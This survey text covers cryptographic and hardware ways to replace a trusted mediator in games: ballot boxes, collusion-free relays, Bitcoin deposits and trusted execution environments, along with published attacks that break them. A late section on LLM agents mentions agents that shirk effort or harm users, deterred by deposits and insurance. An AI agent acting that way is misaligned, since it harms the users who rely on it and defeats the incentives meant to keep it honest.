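Dodis and Rabin define a *ballot box* as envelopes plus a random shuffle. In *The Security Power of the Ballot Box*, Lepinski and Micali (2005) showed that players with a ballot box can securely compute any function, no matter how many of them collude or how much computing power they have.

*Perfect Implementation* (Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali, 2010) uses the same devices to reproduce more than a mediator's outcomes. In an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, an auctioneer who opens the bids in private could insert a fake one or leak the real ones later. Opening them in public prevents cheating but reveals everyone's bid. Izmalkov and colleagues replace both kinds of auctioneer with a *verifiable mediator*, who acts entirely in public but never learns the bids.

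They call an implementation *perfect* if it preserves three things:

- **Strategies.** Each player's strategies match those in the original game one for one and lead to the same outcomes. Every equilibrium therefore survives, and no new ones appear. Ordinary cheap-talk implementations guarantee only the equilibrium they were built for.
- **Privacy.** Any group of players learns exactly what it would have learned in the original game.
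- **Effort.** The number of steps grows only in proportion to the length of the original calculation. For two players, a simpler method would be to put the outcome for each pair of reports in its own envelope. But if each report were 150 bits long, this would take $2^{300}$ envelopes, more than there are particles in the universe.

The players hand in their envelopes at the start and do nothing afterwards, so they have no chance to signal during the computation. Each bit of a player's report takes five envelopes, which contain the numbers 1 to 5 in an order that represents 0 or 1. The mediator computes by rearranging envelopes. One basic step finds the *inverse* of an order, which lists the position of each number. For example, the inverse of 2 3 1 5 4 is 3 1 2 5 4, because 1 is in third place, 2 is in first place, and so on. Suppose a sealed row contains 2 3 1 5 4:

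1. The mediator publicly makes a second row of envelopes containing 1 2 3 4 5. It puts each envelope of the first row into a larger envelope together with the one below it.
2. A machine like the ones used for bingo shuffles the five large envelopes.
3. The mediator opens the large envelopes, keeps the pairs together, and opens only the envelopes from the first row. Suppose these now read 5 1 4 2 3.
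4. The mediator moves the pairs until the first row reads 1 2 3 4 5. The second row, still sealed, now contains 3 1 2 5 4.

The mediator has found the inverse without anyone learning either order. The shuffle made the row that everyone saw equally likely to be any of the 120 possible orders, whatever the original was. With similar steps for combining and copying rows, the mediator can carry out any calculation.

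The opened numbers are random and everybody has seen them, so the players could use them as a public coin in a later game. In *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model*, Alwen, shelat and Visconti point out that an earlier ballot-box protocol left players with shared randomness of this kind, and so didn't reproduce the original game perfectly. They say later work fixed the problem. In it, Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali defined a stronger form of security and used it to achieve correlated equilibria perfectly.

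### A relay that filters messages

Izmalkov and colleagues argue that a shuffling machine is easier to trust than a mediator, and that lotteries and casinos already rely on such machines. But the players have to be in the same room to watch it. Abraham and colleagues object that nobody can build envelopes and ballot boxes under standard assumptions about computers and networks.

Alwen, shelat and Visconti explain that a digital ballot box needs someone to do the shuffling, and the security of the whole computation would depend on that party, who would have to be trusted as much as a mediator. A digital envelope can't both hide its contents perfectly and fully commit the sender to them. If a message hides its contents perfectly, other contents could have produced the same message, and a sender with enough computing power could later claim to have sent those. Physical devices also have problems,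 since colluders might signal to each other by marking an envelope or even warming it.

In 2008, they proposed a digital alternative that adds randomness instead of removing it. The players send all their messages through a relay, which re-randomises them. Suppose a player sends (9, 9) because an odd first number is the agreed signal for 1. The relay multiplies the two parts by $2^s$ and $8^s$ for a random $s$. If $s$ is 1, the result is (18, 3), which still decrypts to C, but its first number is even. The accomplice learns nothing from that number, because the sender couldn't predict $s$.

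They used the relay to build a protocol for *commitments*, the digital counterpart of sealed envelopes. The sender gives the relay a commitment to a message, and the relay sends the receiver a commitment to that commitment, like one envelope inside another. To reveal the message, the relay passes it on with a zero-knowledge proof that it is the message that was committed. The receiver never sees any random number the sender chose.

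They call the relay a mediator, but it needs much less trust than the mediators of game theory. In the strongest version of their protocols, a dishonest relay can let colluders talk and can stop the protocol, but it can't read the honest players' secrets or falsify the results. They suggest that the US Federal Communications Commission, which wants to prevent collusion, could act as the relay in its own radio spectrum auctions. Bidders would then no longer have to worry about insiders leaking their bids.

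The relay could also split the players into groups that each unknowingly run a separate computation. To prevent this, the players need a PKI, or a relay that is honest at least while it distributes their keys.

Players can also signal by choosing when to abort, which can convey about six bits in a protocol with 64 rounds. Alwen, shelat and Visconti accepted this leak, but Alwen, Katz and colleagues reduced it to a single bit. If a player aborts, the relay sends the others sealed dummy messages, so they find out only at the end that someone has aborted and never learn who did or when. This second protocol works for any number of players and any function.

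Preventing collusion requires some restriction on how players communicate. *Collusion-Preserving Computation* (Alwen, Katz and colleagues, 2011) notes that collusion-free protocols are generally impossible if every pair of players has a direct channel, as most cheap-talk protocols require. The relay prevents collusion only if the players have no other way to communicate. A server could have replaced the auctioneer in the Maccabi auction because the bidders were already in separate rooms without phones.

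In *Collusion-Preserving Computation Without a Mediator*, Ciampi, Lu and Zikas (2020) call such isolation extreme and replace the relay with a broadcast channel and trusted hardware tokens. Their protocol adds no means of collusion as long as nobody aborts. If someone does, the protocol identifies them and still provides the usual security of MPC.

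## Can deposits and public ledgers make players carry a protocol through?

Cleve's theorem implies that when half or more of the players may deviate, messages alone can't guarantee that everyone gets the output if anyone does. But the players can make quitting expensive by each putting down a deposit beforehand. A player who takes the output and leaves then forfeits money to the others.

If the players asked a bank to hold the deposits and decide who forfeits them, they would again depend on a trusted party, although one that never sees their private information. Cryptographers have therefore turned to Bitcoin, a digital currency whose record of payments, or *ledger*, is public and maintained jointly by many computers. A Bitcoin payment can carry conditions, such as requiring the recipient to publish a certain secret or wait until a certain time before spending the money. The computers that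 maintain the ledger check these conditions, so nobody has to hold the money in the meantime.

### A lottery for two

*Secure Multiparty Computations on Bitcoin* (Andrychowicz, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2013) uses such conditions to run a lottery without an organiser. Two players bet one coin each, and the winner takes both. Ordinary MPC can choose the winner at random, but it can't stop the loser from quitting or make the loser pay.

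Each player picks a random string of either 128 or 129 bits and publishes its *hash*, a short fingerprint from which nobody can work out the string. The players then put both bets into one payment. Player 1 can collect it if the strings have the same length, and player 2 can if they don't. To collect, the winner has to publish both strings, which must match the hashes.

The players' bets are already locked in when they reveal their strings. A loser who refuses to reveal its string can't recover its bet, but it can stop the winner from collecting. Each player therefore also deposits two coins, which it gets back if it publishes its string before a deadline. If it misses the deadline, the other player takes the deposit. A winner whose opponent misses the deadline loses its own bet of one coin but collects the two-coin deposit, so it ends up one coin ahead, as if it had been paid normally.

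Andrychowicz and colleagues carried out these transactions on the real Bitcoin network. With $n$ players, however, each must deposit $n(n-1)$ times the bet, enough to pay every other player the whole pot. For ten players, the multiple is 90.

### Claim or refund

In 2014, Bentov and Kumaresan extended the idea to any computation in *How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols*. Their protocols use a payment called *claim-or-refund*, in which the sender deposits a sum for a particular receiver and sets a condition and a deadline. The receiver can claim the money by publishing a secret that meets the condition in time. Otherwise, the sender gets the money back. Each payment takes only two Bitcoin transactions.

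The players first run an ordinary MPC protocol, which doesn't have to be fair. Instead of the output, it gives each player one share of the output, along with commitments that let everyone check the other shares later. The players need all the shares to recover the output, so a player who quits at this stage has learned nothing. Suppose that there are two players, the output is 1, and the shares are $T_1 = 3$ and $T_2 = 5$, which add up to 1 modulo 7. (Each share also comes with a long random number, so that nobody can find it by testing every possibility against the commitment.)

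Anyone who reads the ledger will see the shares that the players publish, which in Chicken would reveal both recommendations. To prevent this, each player can enter a random bit into the MPC protocol. The protocol represents C as 0 and D as 1, and adds each player's bit to that player's recommendation modulo 2. The output is then a pair of disguised recommendations, and each player can uncover only its own.

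If the deposits are 10 coins each, the exchange goes like this:

1. Player 1 deposits 10 coins, which player 2 can claim by showing both $T_1$ and $T_2$ by Friday.
2. Player 2 deposits 10 coins, which player 1 can claim by showing $T_1$ by Wednesday.
3. Player 1 shows $T_1$ and takes player 2's deposit. Player 2 now knows both shares and therefore the output.
4. Player 2 shows $T_1$ and $T_2$ and takes player 1's deposit. Player 1 now knows the output too.

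Both players end up with the money they started with. The table shows what happens if one of them stops earlier.

| Who stops, and when | Who learns the output | Player 1's balance | Player 2's balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, before step 1 | Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2, before step 2 | Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1, before step 3 | Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2, before step 4 | Player 2 | +10 | −10 |

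Player 2 has to show both shares in step 4. If $T_2$ were enough, player 2 could skip its own deposit, show $T_2$ and take player 1's 10 coins. Player 1 would learn the output but lose 10 coins. Player 1's deadline also has to come before player 2's. If both fell on Friday, player 1 could claim at the last minute and leave player 2 no time to use $T_1$.

### How large the deposit has to be

Player 2 is the only one who can learn the output and then quit. It already knows the output $a$ when it decides, so the deposit $x$ has to be large enough for every possible output:

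$$x \ge u_2(\text{quit} \mid a) - u_2(\text{finish} \mid a).$$

Suppose the payoffs in Chicken are in coins. If player 2 is told to play C, it expects 5/2 from finishing the protocol and obeying. If it quits and player 1 plays C, player 2 can dare and get 5. A deposit of 5/2 therefore removes the incentive to quit, even if player 1 doesn't punish it for quitting. If player 1 plays C only two-thirds of the time after player 2 quits, player 2 gains only 5/6 by quitting, so a deposit of 5/6 is enough.

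Deposits can also help when the players have no credible punishment. In Hubáček and colleagues' game with the extra action Out, a player told to play Bottom expects 6.50 from obeying but gets 9 if the protocol breaks down and both choose Out. Quitting would therefore gain this player 2.50, so a deposit of that amount deters it.

When players post deposits, the payoffs determine how large the deposits must be instead of how long the conversation must last. Abraham and colleagues' lower bound on that length doesn't apply, because it assumes that talk is free. Two players always need only two deposits and two claims, whereas releasing the output gradually takes many rounds.

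### More players

With three players, a simple chain of deposits doesn't work. Suppose player 1's deposit goes to player 2, player 2's to player 3, and player 3's to player 1. Player 1 claims first by showing $T_1$, then player 3 claims by showing $T_1$ and $T_3$. If players 1 and 2 are colluding, they now have all three shares and can stop. Player 3 can't compute the output without $T_2$, and it has no compensation because the 10 coins it received from player 2 only offset the 10 it paid to player 1.

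Bentov and Kumaresan solve this with a "ladder" of deposits. For three players and a penalty of 10 coins, it works as follows:

1. Players 1 and 2 each deposit 10 coins, which player 3 can claim by showing all three shares.
2. Player 3 deposits 20 coins, which player 2 can claim by showing $T_1$ and $T_2$.
3. Player 2 deposits 10 coins, which player 1 can claim by showing $T_1$.

The players claim these in reverse order, beginning with player 1. If everyone finishes, they all break even. Player 3 is the first to have all the shares. If player 3 stops there, players 1 and 2 get back their deposits from the first step and each ends up 10 coins ahead, while player 3 loses 20.

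A coalition of any size that quits after learning the output pays one penalty to each player outside it. If only one player is honest, the coalition pays only one penalty, so that penalty must exceed the most its members could gain in total by quitting.

The ladder needs $2(n-1)$ deposits, so the number of transactions grows in proportion to the number of players. In a lottery, Andrychowicz and colleagues' method needs a number of transactions proportional to the square of the number of players. Neither method avoids large deposits. In Bentov and Kumaresan's lottery, for example, the penalty is the whole pot. The table compares the most any one player has to deposit, excluding the bet.

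| | 2 players | 3 players | 10 players | Transactions grow with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lottery, Andrychowicz and colleagues** | 2 bets | 6 bets | 90 bets | $n^2$ |
| **Lottery, Bentov and Kumaresan** | 2 bets | 6 bets | 90 bets | $n$ |
| **Any computation, Bentov and Kumaresan** | 1 penalty | 2 penalties | 9 penalties | $n$ |

In the last row, ten players together lock up 54 times the penalty. Bartoletti and Zunino (2016), in *Constant-deposit multiparty lotteries on Bitcoin*, later designed a lottery in which each player's deposit stays the same however many people play.

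The ladder is also slow because the deposits and claims have to happen one after another, except that the players make the first-step deposits simultaneously and the last player can claim them all at once. Bitcoin users traditionally wait about an hour to be almost certain that a transaction is final. At that rate, two players need about four hours and ten players need about twenty.

### Playing poker for money

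A poker player who sees a bad hand can leave before the game ends. The ladder doesn't penalise this, because it compensates players only when somebody else has learned the whole output. *How to Use Bitcoin to Play Decentralized Poker* (Kumaresan, Moran and Bentov, 2015) addresses the problem with a "see-saw" arrangement of deposits, in which a player who leaves at any stage pays a penalty to all the others.

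The protocol handles the payoffs as well as the moves. The players deposit their money at the start, and the last stage of the computation determines how to divide it, so the loser can't refuse to pay.

To support this, the ledger must be able to check whether a record of play follows the rules of poker. Bitcoin's programming language couldn't do this in 2015, and Kumaresan and colleagues said it would need new instructions. Another drawback is the large number of transactions that must happen in order, according to slides for Scaling Bitcoin (2015), a developers' workshop. The suggested fix is to move most of the payments off the ledger.

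*Instantaneous Decentralized Poker*, by Bentov, Kumaresan and Miller, uses contracts that keep track of earlier steps. After one setup phase on the ledger, the players can play many games for money by communicating only with each other. *Kaleidoscope*, by David, Dowsley and Larangeira (2017), presents another protocol designed specifically for poker, which also distributes the winnings and fines players who quit.

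### Fairness without fines

A fine works only if the players can estimate what a quitter stands to gain. Choudhuri, Green and colleagues argue in *Fairness in an Unfair World* (2017) that they often can't. For example, a bidder who learns that she has lost an auction might blame a network failure, demand a new auction and narrowly outbid the winner. No practical deposit will stop her if winning is worth enough to her.

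Their method uses a public bulletin board instead. Anyone can post a message on it and receive proof of posting. Nobody can erase a message or forge a proof. The board can be a ledger or the public logs that Google keeps of website security certificates.

With two players, the method works like this:

1. Each player picks a long random number. The players run an ordinary MPC protocol that encrypts the output so that only someone with proof that both numbers are on the board can decrypt it.
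2. The players send each other their random numbers.
3. Either player posts both numbers, and both players use the proof to decrypt the output.

If player 2 quits during the first step, it may have the encrypted output while player 1 has nothing. But player 1 will then withhold its random number, so player 2 can't decrypt the output. If player 2 waits until it has player 1's number and then quits, it still has to post both numbers on the board to learn the output, so player 1 can read them and decrypt the output too.

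This restores fairness in Cleve's sense, but it doesn't set a deadline. In a game where the players have to act at a fixed time, player 2 could post the numbers so late that player 1 may not be able to read them before acting.

The encryption is the difficult part. One option is *witness encryption*, which locks a message so that anyone with a solution to a given problem, in this case the proof of posting, can open it. Choudhuri and colleagues consider the known constructions too inefficient for practical use. The other option is to give each player a secure processor that holds the key and decrypts the output only when shown a valid proof. The same researchers built a working version of this option. Players would still need the board, because Cleve's result holds even if they have secure processors.

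If the board or the processors fail, the players lose only the guarantee of fairness. The underlying MPC protocol still keeps their inputs private and the output correct.

If one company runs the board, the players have to trust that company to keep it secure. On ledgers like Bitcoin's, the proof of posting is the solution to a series of computational puzzles. An attacker with enough time and computing power could solve them in private and decrypt the output without posting anything. A secure processor can make this harder by accepting only proofs produced within a limited time.

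All the players also need access to the same board, but some ledgers restrict who can read or write. *How to Design Fair Protocols in the Multi-Blockchain Setting* (Gaddam, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2023) studies groups whose members use different ledgers.

### After the output arrives

Deposits and bulletin boards help the players get their recommendations but don't make anyone follow them. In the game with Out, for example, a player told to play Middle can finish the protocol, get its deposit back, and then gain by showing the other player its record of the conversation. No deposit in the protocol prevents this, because the player breaks the plan only after completing the protocol.

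The players could extend the deposits to cover their moves if they make those moves on the ledger, as in online poker. They could then achieve more than a mediator can. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator can't persuade anyone to cooperate, but two players could each put down a deposit that they lose by defecting. If the players move elsewhere, such as on a road, the ledger has no record of who swerved.

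A player who quits may also gain more than it loses. For example, it might have an outside bet on the game that the others don't know about when they agree on the deposit. The others then receive compensation but still have to act without their recommendations.

### Delays on the ledger

These deadlines work only if the ledger records every valid transaction within a known maximum time. In the two-player exchange, suppose that player 2 tries to claim player 1's deposit on Thursday, but the computers that maintain the ledger keep the claim off it until after Friday. Player 1 may see $T_2$ in the unrecorded claim and learn the output. It also gets its own deposit back and keeps the 10 coins it took from player 2, even though player 2 followed the protocol.

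Player 1 would therefore pay up to 10 coins to have the claim delayed. A larger deposit makes quitting less attractive, but it also raises the largest bribe player 1 would pay.

Refunds could also fail because a Bitcoin transaction then referred to an earlier one by its hash. Somebody could alter the earlier transaction slightly on its way to the ledger, without changing whom it paid. This would change its hash, so a refund that the players had signed in advance would no longer work. In experiments on the Bitcoin network, Malinowski, Mazurek and their co-authors found that such alterations were very easy to make and usually succeeded. The protocol in *Fair Two-Party Computations via Bitcoin Deposits* (2013), also by Andrychowicz and colleagues, assumed a version of Bitcoin without this weakness. They later modified the protocol to remove this assumption.

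### Deposits and rewards for AI agents

Some recent proposals apply these ideas to AI agents that work together without trusting one another. *DAO-Agent* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a ledger to divide a reward among agents built on large language models. Each agent receives its *Shapley value*, the average amount it adds to the group's result over all the orders in which the agents could join.

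To calculate this for ten agents, the system has to evaluate 1,024 possible groups, which would be very expensive on a ledger. Instead, a coordinator does the calculation off the ledger and gives the ledger a short zero-knowledge proof that the result is correct. The agents commit to their work beforehand, so they can't change it after seeing what the others did.

The experiments used between four and ten agents that traded cryptocurrency on historical prices. Xia and colleagues report that checking the proof used about 27,000 units of gas, the measure of computing work on the Ethereum ledger, however many agents took part. Doing the whole calculation on the ledger would have used 28.6 million units for ten agents. With ten agents, the coordinator needed about twelve minutes to produce the proof.

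These experiments measured cost and speed, and none of the agents tried to cheat. Xia and colleagues argue that honest participation is each agent's best strategy, but their proof covers only agents that alter their committed work or falsify the calculation. It doesn't cover an agent that makes little effort in the first place, although they list this as a threat. The players still depend on the coordinator, which can't falsify the rewards, but nobody gets paid if it stops.

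Hu and Chen (2026) propose in *Insured Agents* that an insurer put down a deposit on an agent's behalf in return for a premium. If the agent harms a user, the user files a claim, and the insurer either pays it or disputes it before a verifier. The agent may also put down a smaller deposit, which the insurer keeps if the agent misbehaved.

They show that honest behaviour is an equilibrium under certain conditions. The insurer's deposit has to cover the user's loss, and disputing a wrongly rejected claim has to be worthwhile for the user. The agent's own incentive depends on

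$$S_A + V_{\text{future}} > G,$$

where $S_A$ is the agent's deposit, $V_{\text{future}}$ is the value of its future business, and $G$ is what it would gain by misbehaving.

The insurer's deposit doesn't appear in this condition, because it compensates the user but costs the agent nothing. Suppose an agent could gain 50 by causing a loss of 200. The insurer needs a deposit of 200, but the agent is deterred by the risk of losing its own deposit of, say, 20 and future business worth 40. If its owner could replace it with a new agent under another name, the future business would be worth little, and the agent's own deposit would have to exceed 50. The same rule applies to a player who might quit a protocol.

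Hu and Chen have not tested their design. Their proof assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake, which is much harder to achieve here than in the earlier protocols. A ledger can check whether a player published the right secret by the deadline, but whether an agent did its job properly is often a matter of judgement. Insurers would therefore need access to the agents' private records, and Hu and Chen suggest using trusted hardware to provide it.

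## Can trusted hardware take the mediator's place?

In the bulletin-board method, secure processors only withheld the output until somebody posted both random numbers. Such a processor could also do the mediator's whole job. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is an area of a processor meant to keep code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. The players would load the mediator's program into a TEE, send it their types and receive their recommendations.

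The processor stops other software on the machine, including the operating system, from reading or changing the program, and it encrypts whatever the program stores in ordinary memory. It also provides *remote attestation*, a signed statement of which program it is running. People elsewhere can verify the signature with the manufacturer's public key and then send the program encrypted messages.

TEEs differ in how much they protect. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys six systems. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of an application, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect entire virtual machines, which are complete computers simulated in software. Nvidia's H100 extends protection to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run large AI models.

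Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. TDX can protect existing programs without extensive changes, but players who want to know what they are relying on will have to examine an operating system as well as the mediator's program.

### A draw in Chicken, step by step

Suppose player 1 owns a machine with a TEE, and the two drivers agree to use it. The simplest program would draw one of the three pairs and send each player their half. But if player 1 were told C, they could restart the program until they were told D. Forough and colleagues list such rollbacks among the main practical limits of TEEs, because attestation identifies the program but doesn't show whether anyone has returned it to an earlier state.

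The players can avoid this by fixing the draw before the program starts:

1. Each player picks a number from 0 to 2 and a long random string, and publishes a hash of the two together.
2. The players write a short program that contains both hashes. It accepts a number and a string for each hash, adds the numbers modulo 3, and picks (C, C) for 0, (D, C) for 1 and (C, D) for 2. It encrypts each player's half using that player's string as the key.
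3. Player 1 loads the program. The program creates a key pair and keeps the secret key inside the TEE. The processor signs a statement containing the program's hash and the new public key.
4. Player 2 checks the statement.
5. Both players encrypt their numbers and strings with the program's public key and send them in. If both picked 2, the sum is 4, or 1 modulo 3, so player 1 dares. Player 1 passes on player 2's encrypted half.

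Restarting the program now produces the same draw. Player 1 also can't replace player 2's half with a false one, because it doesn't know player 2's string. The two encrypted halves should have the same length, since player 1 can see how long they are.

Before sending anything in step 5, player 2 needs to check several things:

- The signature must trace back to the manufacturer's key, which shows that a genuine processor produced the statement.
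- The hash must match the program that the players wrote. An old statement can't pass this check, because the program contains player 2's new hash.
- The firmware must be up to date. In August 2026, for example, Intel (2026) released updates for high-severity flaws in TDX.
- Debug mode must be off, because it lets the machine's owner read the protected memory.
- Player 2 must encrypt its message with the public key in the statement and no other.

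The last check can be hard to carry out over an ordinary internet connection. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar tested seven ways of tying an attestation to the connection it arrives on. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that with all seven, a client could verify a genuine machine and still encrypt its data to a malicious one.

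If somebody else hosts the machine, player 1 has to make the same checks.

### What perfect hardware could do

Pass, Shi and Tramèr (2017), in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, worked out what players could achieve if the hardware worked exactly as specified. In their model, a processor runs any program it is given, stores the program's state between runs, and signs each output together with the program. All processors sign with the same key, which belongs to the manufacturer, so a signature doesn't reveal which processor produced it.

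Such hardware can do things that cryptography alone can't. For example, a hospital could use it to hand over a database that answers only a limited number of questions. Software alone can't enforce the limit, because whoever holds a copy can restart it. Pass and colleagues prove that this is true even if the holder can't read the program.

If both players have such a processor, they can securely compute any function. The two processors establish a shared key, exchange the players' inputs in encrypted form, and each compute the result. The amount of cryptography doesn't depend on the length of the program.

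If even one player lacks the hardware, this becomes impossible under a strict definition of security called *universal composability*, which requires a protocol to stay secure whatever else is running at the same time. The impossibility applies to the draw above because only player 1 has a TEE.

A signed statement creates a problem because player 2 can show it to outsiders to prove that somebody with such a processor took part, whereas a mediator's private message would leave no proof. If both players had processors, the statement would prove nothing, since player 2 could have produced it on its own processor.

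Pass and colleagues avoid this problem with an extra setup step, which a trusted party such as the manufacturer performs once for everybody. Each player can request its own identity key but never does. Instead of the signed statement, player 2 receives a proof that the sender has either a valid statement or player 2's identity key. Player 2 knows that nobody has its key, so the proof convinces it that the sender has a valid statement. Outsiders learn nothing from the proof, because player 2 could have requested the key and made the proof itself. A single server with a TEE can then compute for any number of players without one.

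The hardware doesn't prevent players from revealing their recommendations. In the game with the extra action Out, a player told to play Middle gains by proving this to the other player. With a mediator, the player could only claim to have been told Middle. After a draw like the one above, the player can prove it by revealing its number and string, which match the hash it published.

### Clocks and fairness

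Player 1 controls what leaves its machine, so it can read its own recommendation and then withhold player 2's. Cleve's theorem still applies to players with secure processors, unless the processors also have clocks that their owners can't change.

If both players have such clocks, they can compute any function with a weak form of fairness. Each processor calculates the output but schedules its release for a very distant round. The processors then take turns sending acknowledgements, each of which halves the recipient's waiting time. Suppose both releases were first set for round 1,024, and player 1 blocks all further messages once its own release has moved to round 16. Player 2's release is then set for round 32 at the latest. In general, if one player learns the output by round $r$, the other learns it by round $2r$. This guarantee doesn't help if the drivers have to act in round 20, because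 player 2 might not have the output by then.

Two players can toss a fair coin if just one of them has a trusted processor with a clock. In round 3, the processor sends the result to the player who has no hardware, and in round 4 it shows the result to its owner. The owner can block the message, but must decide whether to do so before seeing the result. If no message arrives, the other player tosses their own coin.

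The same order would work for the draw in Chicken. Player 2 would receive its half first, and player 1 would see its own half one round later, whatever player 2 did. If player 1 blocked the message, player 2 would know to dare.

Pass and colleagues prove that one clock isn't enough for every function, using the example of two parties exchanging signatures on a contract. If the party due to send the last message doesn't send it, that party still gets the other's signature, so fairness requires that the other party get one too. The last message is therefore unnecessary. The same reasoning applies to each earlier message until none are left, but neither party can get the other's signature without any messages.

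This argument fails with two clocks because removing each message can lengthen the wait for the output, which eventually becomes too long. With only one clock, the party without hardware can simulate the passing of time on its own computer and get its output immediately. This shortens the wait at every second step, so the argument holds.

### Cost

MPC's extra computation hardly matters for a draw as small as the one in Chicken, but a mediator's program may be large. According to Forough and colleagues, MPC multiplies the work by 100 to 10,000, so a calculation that normally takes one second would take between 100 seconds and almost three hours.

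TEEs add far less overhead. In benchmarks the survey cites, protected GPUs running language models lost only 4 to 8% of their throughput, and less when they handled many requests together. Another system had negligible overhead running chat models with more than 30 billion parameters in protected virtual machines.

Some systems save more time by protecting only part of a model, which can be risky. One common shortcut reuses secret values computed in advance. In 2026, researchers exploited this reuse to recover the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters in about six minutes.

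### Attacks on the memory

Real TEEs have repeatedly fallen short of their security guarantees. Processors start executing instructions before checking whether they are allowed, and Foreshadow, a 2018 attack on SGX, exploited this. The processor discards the results of forbidden instructions, but an attacker can reconstruct secret data from the traces they leave.

Three attacks published in 2025 used an *interposer*, a small circuit board that the attacker inserts between the processor and its memory. WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, only reads the data passing through the board. The memory encryption is deterministic, so the same value stored in the same place is always encrypted the same way, and an attacker can build a dictionary that maps encrypted values to the originals. If a program stored a recommendation in a fixed place, the dictionary would need only two entries,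 one for C and one for D.

Battering RAM instead misdirects the processor's memory requests, so the attacker can read and change protected data. KU Leuven, where some of its inventors work, says the device costs less than 50 euros. Intel acknowledges that both attacks can expose SGX's attestation keys.

These two attacks worked on an older type of memory, DDR4. The WireTap team then extended its method to DDR5, which newer servers use, in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). They built the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine whose status was fully up to date. With that key, they could sign statements for programs running without any protection. They could also present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. On AMD's hardware, they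 extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine.

The manufacturers don't dispute these findings, but say they never promised protection against such attacks. Intel's notice about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has also indicated that an update can't change how its current processors encrypt memory.

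De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, went further with an interposer built from parts costing $159. An attacker who already controls the machine's software can install it in minutes and carry out the rest of the attack through software. The interposer drops some writes to memory, so the processor reads old data. The processor accepts that data because it checks that data decrypts correctly but not that it is current.

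On TDX, this lets an attacker start a virtual machine with any program and replace the recorded hash with that of a trusted program. The processor then signs the false hash with its genuine key. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, and Intel and AMD again said the attack falls outside their threat models.

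### Attacks by software alone

The manufacturers can't give this answer for attacks that require no physical access to the hardware, because TEEs are supposed to withstand malicious software on the host. Several attacks published in 2026 broke SEV-SNP this way.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) demonstrates an attack that changes how data travels between parts of the chip, which makes the chip's security processor skip part of the setup. The attacker can then read and change protected memory and forge attestations. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a later attack that gets the same results by diverting the security processor's own reads and writes to a device the attacker controls.

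Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) found in *StackWarp* that a host can interfere with protected programs if simultaneous multithreading is on. This feature lets one processor core run two streams of instructions at once. Zhang's institute, CISPA, lists five generations of AMD processors as affected.

Another attack defeats the check that the firmware is up to date. AMD's processors derive a different signing key for each firmware version by hashing a root secret repeatedly, with fewer repetitions for newer versions. Someone who steals one version's key can hash it further to get the keys for older versions, but can't work backwards to get newer ones. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret from the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, which let them forge attestations for any version. They reported the flaws to AMD, which published a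 security notice about the first stage of the attack in May 2026.

A host may also learn something by watching which parts of memory a program uses. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to such an attack on TDX and says programmers can prevent it by following Intel's guidelines. In Chicken, a program that looks up the drawn pair in a table may reveal the draw by which entry it reads. Calculating the recommendations with formulas such as $d_1 = 2r - r^2$ avoids this, because the program then uses the same parts of memory for every draw.

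### When a player owns the machine

Excluding physical attacks is reasonable if a data centre guards the machine. But when player 1 hosts the draw, player 1 guards the machine and would gain from opening it. The table shows the expected payoffs in Chicken if player 2 trusts the hardware.

| What player 1 can do | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing improper** | 3 1/3 | 3 1/3 |
| **Read the protected memory** | 3 2/3 | 2 1/3 |
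| **Forge attestations** | 5 | 1 |

If player 1 can read the memory, it sees both recommendations and dares whenever the draw is (C, C). If it can forge attestations, it can run a program that always tells player 2 to play C. Player 2 won't notice in a single game, because a fair draw tells it to play C two times out of three. Even over ten games, there is an almost 2% chance that fair draws would tell player 2 to play C every time.

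Forgery raises player 1's payoff by 1 2/3 points per game. If a point is worth more than about $96, player 1 recovers the cost of the DDRop parts in one game.

Chuang and colleagues found real systems with this weakness. BuilderNet, for instance, uses TDX to assemble groups of transactions for the Ethereum ledger, so that users don't have to trust the people who run the machines. An operator with a forged attestation could extract secrets and trade ahead of users undetected.

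Some projects have since begun to verify that a machine is in a secure data centre, or to accept only particular processors known to be in safe places. The players then have to trust whoever runs the data centre, who usually has no stake in the game but might take a bribe. De Meulemeester and colleagues also point out that somebody could plant an interposer before delivery, or a government could demand access to the machine.

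### Combining protections

Using hardware from two manufacturers protects against some failures. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) notes that if one manufacturer's supply chain is compromised, attestations from the other's hardware remain valid. In Chicken, the players could run the program on an Intel machine and an AMD machine and accept the draw only if the results matched. A forger would then have to compromise both machines. But each machine would hold the whole draw, so someone who broke into either one could learn both recommendations.

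To protect the recommendations as well, each player can run its side of an MPC protocol in a TEE on its own machine. A player who breaks into its TEE then sees only what it would have seen in the ordinary protocol. As long as the hardware prevents changes to the program, the players can use a faster protocol designed for participants who follow instructions, such as the simpler version of Atallah and colleagues' number search. But a player who can forge attestations can run a different program and cheat. A protocol that withstands cheating removes this risk but loses most of the speed advantage.

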